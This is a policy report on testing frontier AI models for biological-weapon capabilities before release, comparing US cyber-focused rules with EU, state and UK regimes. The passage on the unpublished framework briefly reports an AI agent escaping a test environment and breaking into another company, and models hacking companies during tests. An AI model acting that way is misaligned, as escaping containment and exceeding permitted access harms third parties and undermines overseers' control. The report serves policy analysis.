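# Testing frontier AI models for biological capabilities before release

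## What biological testing before release is, and how it began

Before an AI company releases a new model, it can test whether the model would help someone cause harm with a pathogen or a toxin. Developers have published results of such tests since 2023, sometimes with government institutes or outside specialists taking part, but no US federal rule requires the tests. The federal government now has a process for testing hacking ability. In the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), President Trump directed agencies on 2 June to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of new models and to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to the strongest ones. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the White House completed the framework by its August deadline. The order does not mention biology.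 Should biology have a federal process too, and would the cyber process be a sensible template for it?

### Models and tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can draft letters, write software and answer biology questions, and its developer may not have set out to make it good at biology. Models lose the label as more capable ones appear. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is now far behind the most capable models.

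Biologists also use narrower models, which developers train on protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Melissa Hopkins argues that general language models mostly increase the number of people who could cause harm, while some of the narrower biological models could also make the worst possible harm more severe. Hopkins adds that the distinction is becoming less clear because language models can now work directly with the biological ones.

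A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before its developer releases it to users. The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies, has tried to standardize the vocabulary in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, which covers three common methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that testers can give to many models and repeat over time. In red-teaming, people (usually experts) pose as malicious users and probe the model, changing their approach as it responds. In a controlled trial, one group of people works with the model and another works without it, and researchers compare how they do.

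The timing of a test matters almost as much as its method, because safeguards can change the result. Developers typically measure a model's maximum capability before adding safeguards, then test again afterwards to see how much the safeguards block. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or reserving some abilities for vetted users. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), every member of the Forum has set out such measures.

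If testers ran their tests only after developers had added refusals, they could easily mistake a refusal for an inability. SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biological tests, combines results from several benchmarks into one index. In SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, some newer models score lower than older ones of the same family because their developers had added refusals, not because the models had got worse at biology. Testers therefore put work into elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through better prompts, extra software tools or further training. Poor elicitation gives a low score that makes a model seem safer than it is.

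### Capability, uplift and risk

A model's ability to diagnose a failed school experiment is an example of a capability. Suppose a student mixes yeast, sugar and warm water in a bottle and stretches a balloon over the neck. The yeast should give off gas and fill the balloon, but nothing happens. The student describes the problem to a model, which suggests that the water was too hot and killed the yeast. A teacher could measure this capability without a student by giving the model fifty such problems and marking its answers.

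Uplift is how much better people do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Measuring it requires two groups of students. Suppose 20 of 30 students get the balloon to fill using a textbook and a search engine, and 24 of another 30 succeed when they also have the model. The uplift is about 13 percentage points. If the comparison group had a better textbook, with a good page on what goes wrong with yeast, perhaps 24 of them would succeed too. The uplift would then be zero, although the model's capabilities hadn't changed. Conversely, a mediocre model may help a great deal if the students have no other tools. An uplift figure therefore means little unless we know what the comparison group had.

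Now suppose the school sets the model to refuse homework questions. The model still has the capability, and a tester who switched the setting off would find it, but the students get no benefit unless they find a way around the refusal.

Risk depends on facts that tests of a model don't measure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), lists them: who is using the system and for what purpose, how skilled that person is, whether a laboratory and the necessary materials are within reach, and which safeguards apply. A model can score very well while the risk stays low, because hardly anyone who would misuse it has the means. A small uplift can also matter a good deal. Chan and colleagues point out that a state programme has less to gain from a model in relative terms than a lone amateur, since it already has experts,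 but that a modest improvement to such a programme could count for more in absolute terms.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that experts from more than thirty countries advised on, that the main gap in what researchers know about this subject is how to translate demonstrated capabilities into estimates of risk. They consider it unclear whether present evaluations overstate or understate the danger.

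### Why information is not enough

Part of the difficulty is that causing biological harm takes more than knowledge. Raj Panjabi, the top biosecurity official in the White House in 2023, writes in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026) that even if a model can write a research protocol, a person still has to carry it out. That person needs materials, equipment and a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues report that other experts share this view and add that some materials are regulated and that the procedures are complex and hard for a novice to perform.

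The least visible of these barriers is practised skill, which researchers call tacit knowledge. People learn it by doing a procedure many times and seldom manage to write it down. Someone without it can follow a bread recipe exactly and still bake a flat loaf. In the studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed, AI improved people's performance mainly on digital tasks, while tacit knowledge and physical execution remained substantial barriers in the laboratory.

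Panjabi writes that AI has "not yet" dissolved the physical barriers, which leaves open how long they will last. Bengio and colleagues note that models can already supply some kinds of tacit knowledge, for instance by working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Good advice of this kind might lower the barrier of skill. It is less likely to overcome a shortage of equipment or materials, although it can help there too. A biological test is largely an attempt to measure how far the barrier of skill has fallen.

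Testers cannot directly observe how much AI helps with weapons work. Running a realistic trial, or publishing its results, might break national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and the results might help someone who wants to build such a weapon. Researchers therefore often use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria or making a pharmaceutical, which Bengio and colleagues call benign proxy tasks. These tasks keep the study legal and safe, but they require a further inference from success at the harmless task to success at the harmful one.

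### From GPT-4 to the end of 2025

Biological risk was among the first dangers that developers tested for. OpenAI had experts red-team GPT-4 for it before releasing the model in March 2023. That year, a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology drew wide attention because chatbots gave participants, within an hour, the kind of information that worries biosecurity specialists. Chan and colleagues trace the debate about uplift to that exercise.

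Publications on biological testing multiplied quickly. In December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum issued a brief that listed eighteen public documents reporting or mentioning a biological test, and it described the list as incomplete. Three of the documents date from 2023 and fifteen from 2024. Twelve involve benchmarks, six involve red-teaming and six involve controlled studies with people (some combine two methods). Benchmarks are probably the most common because they are the cheapest to repeat. A developer can run one on every new model but can hardly do the same with a trial that needs dozens of volunteers.

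Over the same period, the companies wrote down what they would do with the results. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three covered biological misuse from the start. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) documents that company frameworks came to share nearly the same biological threshold, which concerns significant help to people with limited scientific training.

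The US government began from a similar worry. President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. It defined a class of powerful models by the serious risks they could pose. The first example was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, followed by hacking and escape from human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, so the definition depended on a model's capabilities rather than what an ordinary user could get from it. The order also directed the Commerce Department to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, giving cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples.

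The law firm Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) explains that, under the order, the Commerce Department had to require developers of such models to supply information on an ongoing basis, including the results of their red-team tests. Covington expected the rules not to cover most AI systems. Until the department wrote its own criteria, they applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and no other subject had its own threshold.

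Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, the American one within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, using benchmarks and red-teaming, and biology was among the subjects. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the American institute access to their major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the testing and did not cover other frontier developers.

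President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which also ended the reporting rules. The future of the AI Safety Institute (AISI) was unclear for some months, and in March the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) advised the administration to have "AISI or its equivalent" develop biosecurity tests. In June the Commerce Department kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, together with agencies that have expertise in biology. The Johns Hopkins center welcomed this but urged CAISI to concentrate on pandemic-scale dangers, because dozens of costly tests for lesser harms would be hard to sustain.

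After January 2025, the federal government still had a body that could test for biological risk, but developers no longer had to report to it, so what they did with their own results became more important. That year, those results changed how companies released their models for the first time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking, and Google DeepMind added precautions for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after an early-warning alert. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI acted because their tests could no longer rule out that their models had crossed a dangerous line, though neither company had definitive evidence that they had. This is a weaker finding than headlines at the time suggested, but a company that waited for definitive evidence might well get it too late.

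### Cyber moves to the front

Until the spring of 2026, company frameworks and federal policy gave biology at least as much priority as cyber. Cyber then moved ahead. In April, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities and could also work out how to exploit them. SecureBio credits Mythos with pushing AI hacking to the top of the American policy agenda, and the June order followed within two months. The Congressional Research Service sees the June order as part of a longer shift from the "AI safety" of the Biden order towards the security of computer systems and infrastructure.

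A trade-press digest, OODA Loop's *All it will take is one screw up*, reports that AI company executives and biosecurity specialists increasingly think biology could be the next field to get the kind of protection that cyber now gets. SecureBio predicts a "Bio Mythos" moment, partly because models' biological scores have risen along with their cyber scores. SecureBio has an interest in the matter, since it makes the tests that governments would then want, but the rise in scores is real. The prediction is harder to assess, because Mythos's abilities could be demonstrated on a computer against real software, whereas laboratory work would still be needed before a model's biological abilities could lead to harm.

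## Where current rules test biology, and where they test only cyber

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is the closest thing the United States has to a federal system for testing frontier models before release. Most of its five sections deal with defending government networks, finding software flaws and prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Only the third sets up testing, and officials had 60 days from 2 June 2026, until 1 August, to carry it out.

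### From benchmark to release

The order first told the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security to develop a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI ...". The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and Homeland Security acts through its cyber defence agency, CISA. The Commerce Department advises through NIST, the parent body of CAISI. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier draft gave Commerce this role without mentioning NIST. The list includes no health agency, although the order allows for coordination with other agencies "as appropriate".

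The officials must then decide how well a model has to score to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the final decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA, but need not consult NIST. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not define the term. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify because the criteria are secret, but developers can ask.

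Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a few banks and electricity companies on 1 March and to everyone else in April. It asks the government whether the model is covered, and the government says yes. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the banks and electricity companies get the model, so from 30 January at the earliest. It may also work with the government to choose these early recipients, which the order calls "trusted partners". The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release, and it sets no limit on how long the narrower release may last.

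The developer can decline all of this. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, an analysis for the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) find no penalty for declining. But they expect that it might make it harder for a company to win government contracts or become a trusted partner for other companies' models.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. Officials therefore cannot read a licensing power into section 3, but they keep any such power they already have under another law. A developer could not sue to enforce the disclaimer, because section 5 provides that the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court.

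For biology, the benchmark matters more than the disclaimer. The Congressional Research Service mentions three ways the process could miss a dangerous model: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The criteria are too narrow for biology by design. A model that gave excellent help with dangerous laboratory work but was mediocre at hacking would not become a covered frontier model, so the rest of the process would never start.

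In practice the gap is probably smaller than that example suggests. The strongest general-purpose models tend to be strong at both biology and cyber, so a model with worrying biological capabilities will often have already raised concerns at the NSA. Once a developer has handed a model over, the order doesn't limit officials to cyber tests. It calls only for "appropriate" terms on matters such as use and confidentiality. Whether those terms would let a government biologist examine the model depends on the framework that officials wrote over the summer. Narrower biological models, however, would escape the process altogether because they have no hacking ability to measure.

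### The unpublished framework

The White House met its deadline but has not published the result. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 3 August that the tests measure hacking capabilities. The official who confirmed this did not immediately say what metrics the government would use or how it would report results. The timing partly explains the focus on cyber. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had reported that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic was invited to discuss the tests at the White House the next day, and OpenAI and Google reportedly were too.

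Little more has come out since. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. Later in August, a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things nobody outside the process knew.

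The best evidence about the framework comes from a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group's own account, describes the framework as a review of certain models whose developers do not release their code. If that is right, the framework does not cover openly released models, whatever their capabilities.

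On 30 October the government replied that it would release nothing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement that the two sides had struck in September. The government did have to supply an index of what it was holding back, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes. It lists 30 records, 60 pages in all:

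- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security from May, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, dated between 25 June and 17 September, that identify the trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model before release

The government's grounds include national security, commercial confidentiality and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, found no court ruling on whether these grounds are valid.

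The first of the 28 messages went out more than five weeks before officials finished the framework, and one day before OpenAI released a model to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The index does not name the companies, so the one-day gap may be a coincidence. But someone in government was evidently clearing trusted partners for a covered model in June, before the rules for doing so were complete.

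There is good but indirect evidence that the framework leaves biology out. The order authorizes only a cyber benchmark, the White House official described only hacking tests, and the framework's title refers to "covered models", a category that the order defines by cyber ability. The seven-page framework could still include a paragraph on biology that outsiders haven't seen. Keeping it secret would be odd, however, because a federal biological test would deter misuse better if people knew it existed.

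### How voluntary the process is

On 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public access. Conner reports that they returned on 1 July. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. The government approved a broad launch on about 8 July.

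The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only, because after what happened to Anthropic no developer could treat a government request as optional. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the one in Lawfare, so they are not independent sources, and the think tank opposes the administration. Still, the events are hard to reconcile with a purely voluntary process. They are also consistent with the letter of the order, because export controls rest on a separate law that the disclaimer in section 3 does not cover.

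The Congressional Research Service describes the Anthropic case as one of "advanced cyber capabilities", but export controls can cover biology too. American rules already restrict the export of some biological materials and equipment, and officials could presumably try the same with a model whose biological abilities alarmed them. They would need some evidence that the model was dangerous, and the order sets up no test that would provide it.

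### What CAISI can test

They could get that evidence from CAISI. In May 2026, the month before the order, CAISI added to its existing access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* names Google and Microsoft among the companies that agreed to give the government access to their models "for national security purposes".

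That phrase is much wider than "advanced cyber capabilities" and plainly includes biological weapons. CAISI's mandate under the AI Action Plan also covers biology, as did the earlier tests of o1. The order does not change this, because section 5 preserves the authority that agencies already have by law. The federal government can therefore still test a new model's biological capabilities before release if the developer agrees.

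For cyber, the government has a standing benchmark, an official who must decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and a set of steps that may follow. For biology, it has access and expertise but no equivalent of the covered frontier model. No rule requires CAISI to run a biological test on a particular model, and if it ran one and found something alarming, no published procedure sets out what the developer or the government should do next.

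The administration's new policy on risky life sciences research, released in July, doesn't supply one. It ends federal funding for certain dangerous experiments and expands independent review of others. It also provides for an interagency group to monitor advances where AI and biology meet, including research done entirely on computers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy works mainly through conditions on research funding, so it gives the government little power over a company that develops a model with its own money.

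### The September accord and Congress

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. It deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An audit can be a serious check if the auditor is independent and has a clear standard to apply. On biology, the companies' standards are still largely ones they wrote themselves, so such an accord may make them keep their promises more carefully without changing what they promised.

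On the day of the accord, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require developers to have certain models evaluated before deployment, but the bill addresses discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and a biological test would fall outside its scope. A discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act outlines security testing for frontier models. The Center for American Progress regards two more recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at the problem.

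### Europe, the states and Britain

The European Union decides which models need evaluation by the computation used to train them rather than by their hacking ability. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must then evaluate it and reduce the risks. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to do this and lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, loss of human control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must therefore assess the biological risks of a model above the threshold even if it is poor at hacking.

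Signatories of the Code must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the European market, and must report on it to the Commission's AI Office. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless they cannot find qualified ones or can show that the model is as safe as one they have already assessed. Signing is optional. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, while Meta refused. The Act binds all five companies regardless, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce this part of it with fines.

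California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers biology more broadly than cyber, the reverse of the federal order. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon. For cyber, the definition includes a model carrying out an attack without meaningful human oversight, which seems to leave out a model that only helps a human hacker. In both cases, the law covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

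SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, but does not prescribe a test. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A developer with weak biological tests could probably comply by publishing an accurate description of them.

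New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, but the developers still do the testing. Both state laws face federal pressure. According to Ropes & Gray, President Trump directed federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI rules, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. If such a standard replaced the state laws without covering biology, developers would have fewer duties on biological risk than they have now.

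Britain has no law of this kind and relies on government testers. The AI Security Institute has separate teams for cyber and for chemical and biological risks, and it tests models before release with their developers' cooperation. Levi and colleagues consider this a more established role for government than the American framework provides, though it is equally voluntary.

| Arrangement | Are biology and cyber named separately? | Is testing before release required? | Who tests? | Status in December 2026 |
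|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No, it names only cyber | No | Federal agencies; the NSA director decides what counts as covered | In effect, with an unpublished framework |
| CAISI agreements | Both fit under "national security" | No | CAISI | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, in the Code | Yes, for models with systemic risk | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | Act binding, Code optional; fines possible since August 2026 |
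| California's SB 53 | Yes | The developer must assess the risks, but chooses the tests | The developer; outside evaluators optional | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Much as in California | The developer | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, in its work | No | The institute | Voluntary |

These arrangements affect one another, because developers usually release the same model in many countries. An American company that tests a model's biological capabilities to satisfy the EU will have the results before its American customers get the model, and California's law will require it to publish a summary. The federal government could ask for the full results at little extra cost to the company.

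The American framework might also affect British testing. One open question Conner lists is whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to a model that the NSA had designated for its hacking ability, and so lose the chance to test the model's biological capabilities before release.

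## The cases for testing biology: a separate regime or a shared one

The federal government could build a new process for testing biology alongside the one for cyber, or it could expand the cyber process to cover biology. Supporters of both options agree that someone should test a model's biological capabilities before release, but they disagree about how to organize the testing.

A testing regime sets out which models to test, who tests them, what criteria they use and what happens afterwards. Biology could have its own rules on every point or share some of them with cyber. Proposals tend to share some elements and separate others, so it helps to identify exactly what each one would keep separate.

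### The case for a separate regime

The case for testing biology starts from the cyber benchmark in Executive Order 14409, which would miss a model that is strong only in biology. For example, a company might build a model for drug discovery and train it mostly on biology papers and laboratory records. The model could be very good at laboratory problems and very bad at finding software flaws. The benchmark would measure its cyber ability accurately but would not show whether its biological abilities were dangerous.

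Testers also generally need laboratory experience to judge whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory, and the agencies that run the cyber benchmark hire mainly for other skills. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), from a panel on which Panjabi sits, argues that evaluating such risks requires "a defensive technology in its own right", in which the United States has invested far too little. If that is right, the technology needs sustained funding. Giving the biological programme its own budget would make that money harder to divert to cyber testing after the next alarming incident involving a model and a computer network.

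Some tests of biological capabilities also take a long time. A tester can watch a model attack a practice network in an afternoon, whereas a trial in which volunteers do laboratory work can take months. Officials who received a new model 30 days before its release could not finish such a trial in time. They would have to rely on studies of earlier models, and someone would need to have commissioned those studies long before.

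The last premise concerns what officials do with a bad result. *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* is a commentary by Ferren and Nguyen for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In it, Ferren sees the order as an attempt to give defenders time to find and fix software flaws before attackers get a comparable model. That explains why the order has developers share a model with trusted partners first. A bank with early access can patch its systems, but early access to a model that is dangerous in biology would not help the bank protect anybody. The people who need the warning are more likely to work at DNA synthesis companies, laboratories and health agencies, and some of their possible responses, such as stockpiling a treatment, take far longer than 30 days.

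This is probably the strongest part of the case, because a better benchmark would not fix the problem. Even a perfect biological test could set off the wrong response if officials added it to the present process.

Together, the premises support a biological regime with its own threshold, testers, studies and response plan, but it is hard to find someone who defends the whole argument. Panjabi and the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, each supply several of the premises, but neither goes as far as proposing a separate regime.

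### Panjabi's triggers

Panjabi's proposal comes from an episode in 2023. The White House Situation Room reported that bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once. Panjabi advised waiting. Officials had agreed beforehand to treat sustained spread from person to person as the sign of a real emergency. They compared records from nearby emergency rooms with those of earlier years and found no unusual rise, so they did not disturb the president. The agreed trigger guarded against both ignoring a real emergency and treating a false alarm as one.

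AI and biology have no such triggers, in Panjabi's view. Bill Gates warned in September 2026 that AI had crossed a threshold in its ability to help with biological attacks. Panjabi agrees that a line was crossed but points out that nothing followed, because nobody had decided in advance what should. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a similar weakness, since it leaves companies largely free to judge when a risk has become serious enough to act on. Panjabi suggests three triggers and pairs each with an action:

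- Someone without advanced biological expertise uses AI to overcome experimental problems that used to require expert judgement. The action is for independent evaluators to red-team models before deployment, instead of the government relying on what companies volunteer.
- Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA synthesis company or runs it through an automated laboratory. The action is to equip biological design systems with watermarking and tracing tools, which the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has also recommended.
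- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous biological work requires. The action is to expand screening by DNA synthesis companies, by laboratories that run experiments for remote customers, and for benchtop machines that make DNA.

For these triggers, Panjabi wants signs that the barrier between knowing and doing has begun to weaken, not simply that a model answered a dangerous question. This standard is higher than that of most benchmarks, and more informative.

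The pairs are less tidy than the Cambodian example. Red-teaming is a way to find out whether a model can stand in for expert judgement, so it is an odd response to learning that a model has already done so. A watermark would have to exist before anyone placed the order it was meant to expose. Panjabi may mean that officials should build these tools now so that they can detect the triggers. That would be sensible, but the three pairs would then describe a warning system, and officials would still have to decide what to do with a model that set it off.

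Panjabi's proposal is neutral between one regime and two. Only its first pair deals with testing before release. The second trigger, an order to a DNA company, will normally come after people have the model, so no pre-release test could catch it. Independent evaluators could red-team a model for biology whether or not the same office also handled cyber. Panjabi asks for biological testing that does not depend on a company's goodwill.

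### The Belfer Center's proposals

In *Deterrence by Resilience*, the Belfer Center's main report on the subject, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) go further and give general-purpose models their own part of the chapter on prevention, apart from the narrower biological tools. They judge that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are together putting abilities that once belonged to state programmes within reach of new actors. They conclude that biological risks increasingly resemble a hybrid of nuclear and cyber risks but remain distinct from both. A testing process copied from either field would probably fit badly, because biological knowledge can spread as easily as software, while the harm could be on a scale that people associate with nuclear weapons.

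Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend a federal framework for advanced models, with thresholds for both computing power and biological capability. Developers above the thresholds would have to carry out biosecurity evaluations before release, watch for misuse afterwards and report incidents. Companies that adopted independent audits and thorough red-teaming could receive tax credits, preference in government purchasing and some protection from lawsuits.

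The thresholds would apply to models and automated laboratories "independently or when combined". For example, a model might give good advice but be unable to make up for a user's poor manual skills. Connecting it to a robotic laboratory could remove that limitation, so the pair might exceed a threshold even if each system falls below it when tested alone. A process that examines only models would miss this, and testers in the cyber process have no reason to look for it.

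Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a regime that is only partly separate. The thresholds would be biological, and the requirements would cover biological design, synthesis and risky research. But the proposal would let a body such as CAISI, which already works on cyber as well, set the standards for testing advanced AI systems. It would also create a legal duty to test, which neither cyber nor biology has at present.

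Another Belfer Center paper, *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, comes closer to a separate regime. It recommends that the government license private technical auditors to enforce biosecurity safeguards on frontier models. The government would define the outcomes that safeguards must achieve, and the auditors would work with technical standards from NIST or CAISI. Biology would then have its own inspectors and its own market for inspections, but the standards would come from a shared source. The paper's broader complaint, which is not specific to biology, is that the United States lacks a comprehensive federal regime for pre-deployment review, outside audits and powers to stop a release.

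### The case for a shared regime

The most direct statement of this case appeared on the day President Trump signed the order, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien's collection of comments from colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. One of them, Theo Bearman, calls the focus on cyber understandable but expects that future models may have dangerous abilities in other fields too. He therefore wants officials to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities when deciding whether a model is "covered", as well as the model's ability to speed up research and development on its own. Otherwise, the government might lack "visibility into other sources of frontier AI risk" until the harm was close.

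Bearman is calling for one designation that covers several dangers. The change is fairly modest on paper, since officials could keep the benchmark, the 30 days of access and the trusted partners, and would add further tests at the start. Bearman does not claim that today's models are as worrying in biology as in cyber. The argument requires only the possibility that the next dangerous ability will emerge in a field other than cyber.

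Vinh Nguyen, who wrote the other half of the Council on Foreign Relations commentary, reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. Nguyen thinks the designation should cover whole AI systems that perform at the state of the art in fields relevant to national security, such as autonomous operations, cyber operations and scientific reasoning. Biology is not among the examples, but scientific reasoning would include much of it. Nguyen's main worry is that few people can evaluate these systems. If officials define a covered model too broadly, they will exhaust those evaluators, but if they define it too narrowly, dangerous abilities will reach the public without being evaluated.

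That shortage is the best practical argument for a shared regime. Testers in every field need some of the same skills, such as getting a model to perform at its best and recognizing when it refuses a task it could do. In Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, warned that the administration's AI policy and its implementation could diverge, partly because of a talent exodus. Two regimes would compete for the remaining experts. Joe O'Brien of IAPS suggests that the government hire a wider set of AI security specialists and keep a reserve of experts with security clearances for emergencies, with biosecurity as well as cyber in mind. A single regime could draw on such a reserve more easily than two could.

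Splitting the work may also confuse developers. CAISI had previously led the government's evaluation of models for national security risks, including cyber, but the order created a parallel track for cyber alone. *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, a set of first reactions by Tess deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, includes a warning from deBlanc-Knowles that companies may no longer know "which agency to work with and on what". DeBlanc-Knowles, who directs technology programmes at the Atlantic Council, another think tank, otherwise considers the order a promising step.

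According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), CAISI's voluntary agreements with major developers focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons together. A developer with such an agreement may now get requests from two groups of federal testers about the same model's hacking ability. The two groups could want different versions of the model on different dates, and could disagree about the result. A new office for biology might add a third set of requests.

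DeBlanc-Knowles's warning suggests where a shared regime might be housed, though DeBlanc-Knowles does not propose one or mention biology. Bearman would widen the designation that the director of the NSA controls, whereas DeBlanc-Knowles's objection points towards returning cyber to CAISI, which used to handle it alongside biology. The two ideas are compatible only if CAISI runs the tests and the NSA director acts on the results, or if someone else makes the final decision.

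Many people who want better biological testing want CAISI to do it. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recommends that CAISI evaluate biological design tools with help from the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that tests AI for national security risks. Specialists would still design the biological tests, but within a body that also covers other dangers.

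A shared regime also has precedents. President Biden's 2023 order and the EU's Code of Practice both put biology and cyber under one set of rules, though the Biden order gave biological models their own computing threshold. These precedents show that lawmakers and officials can write a shared regime without treating every danger alike, but not that such a regime tests biology well.

### How each camp can answer the other

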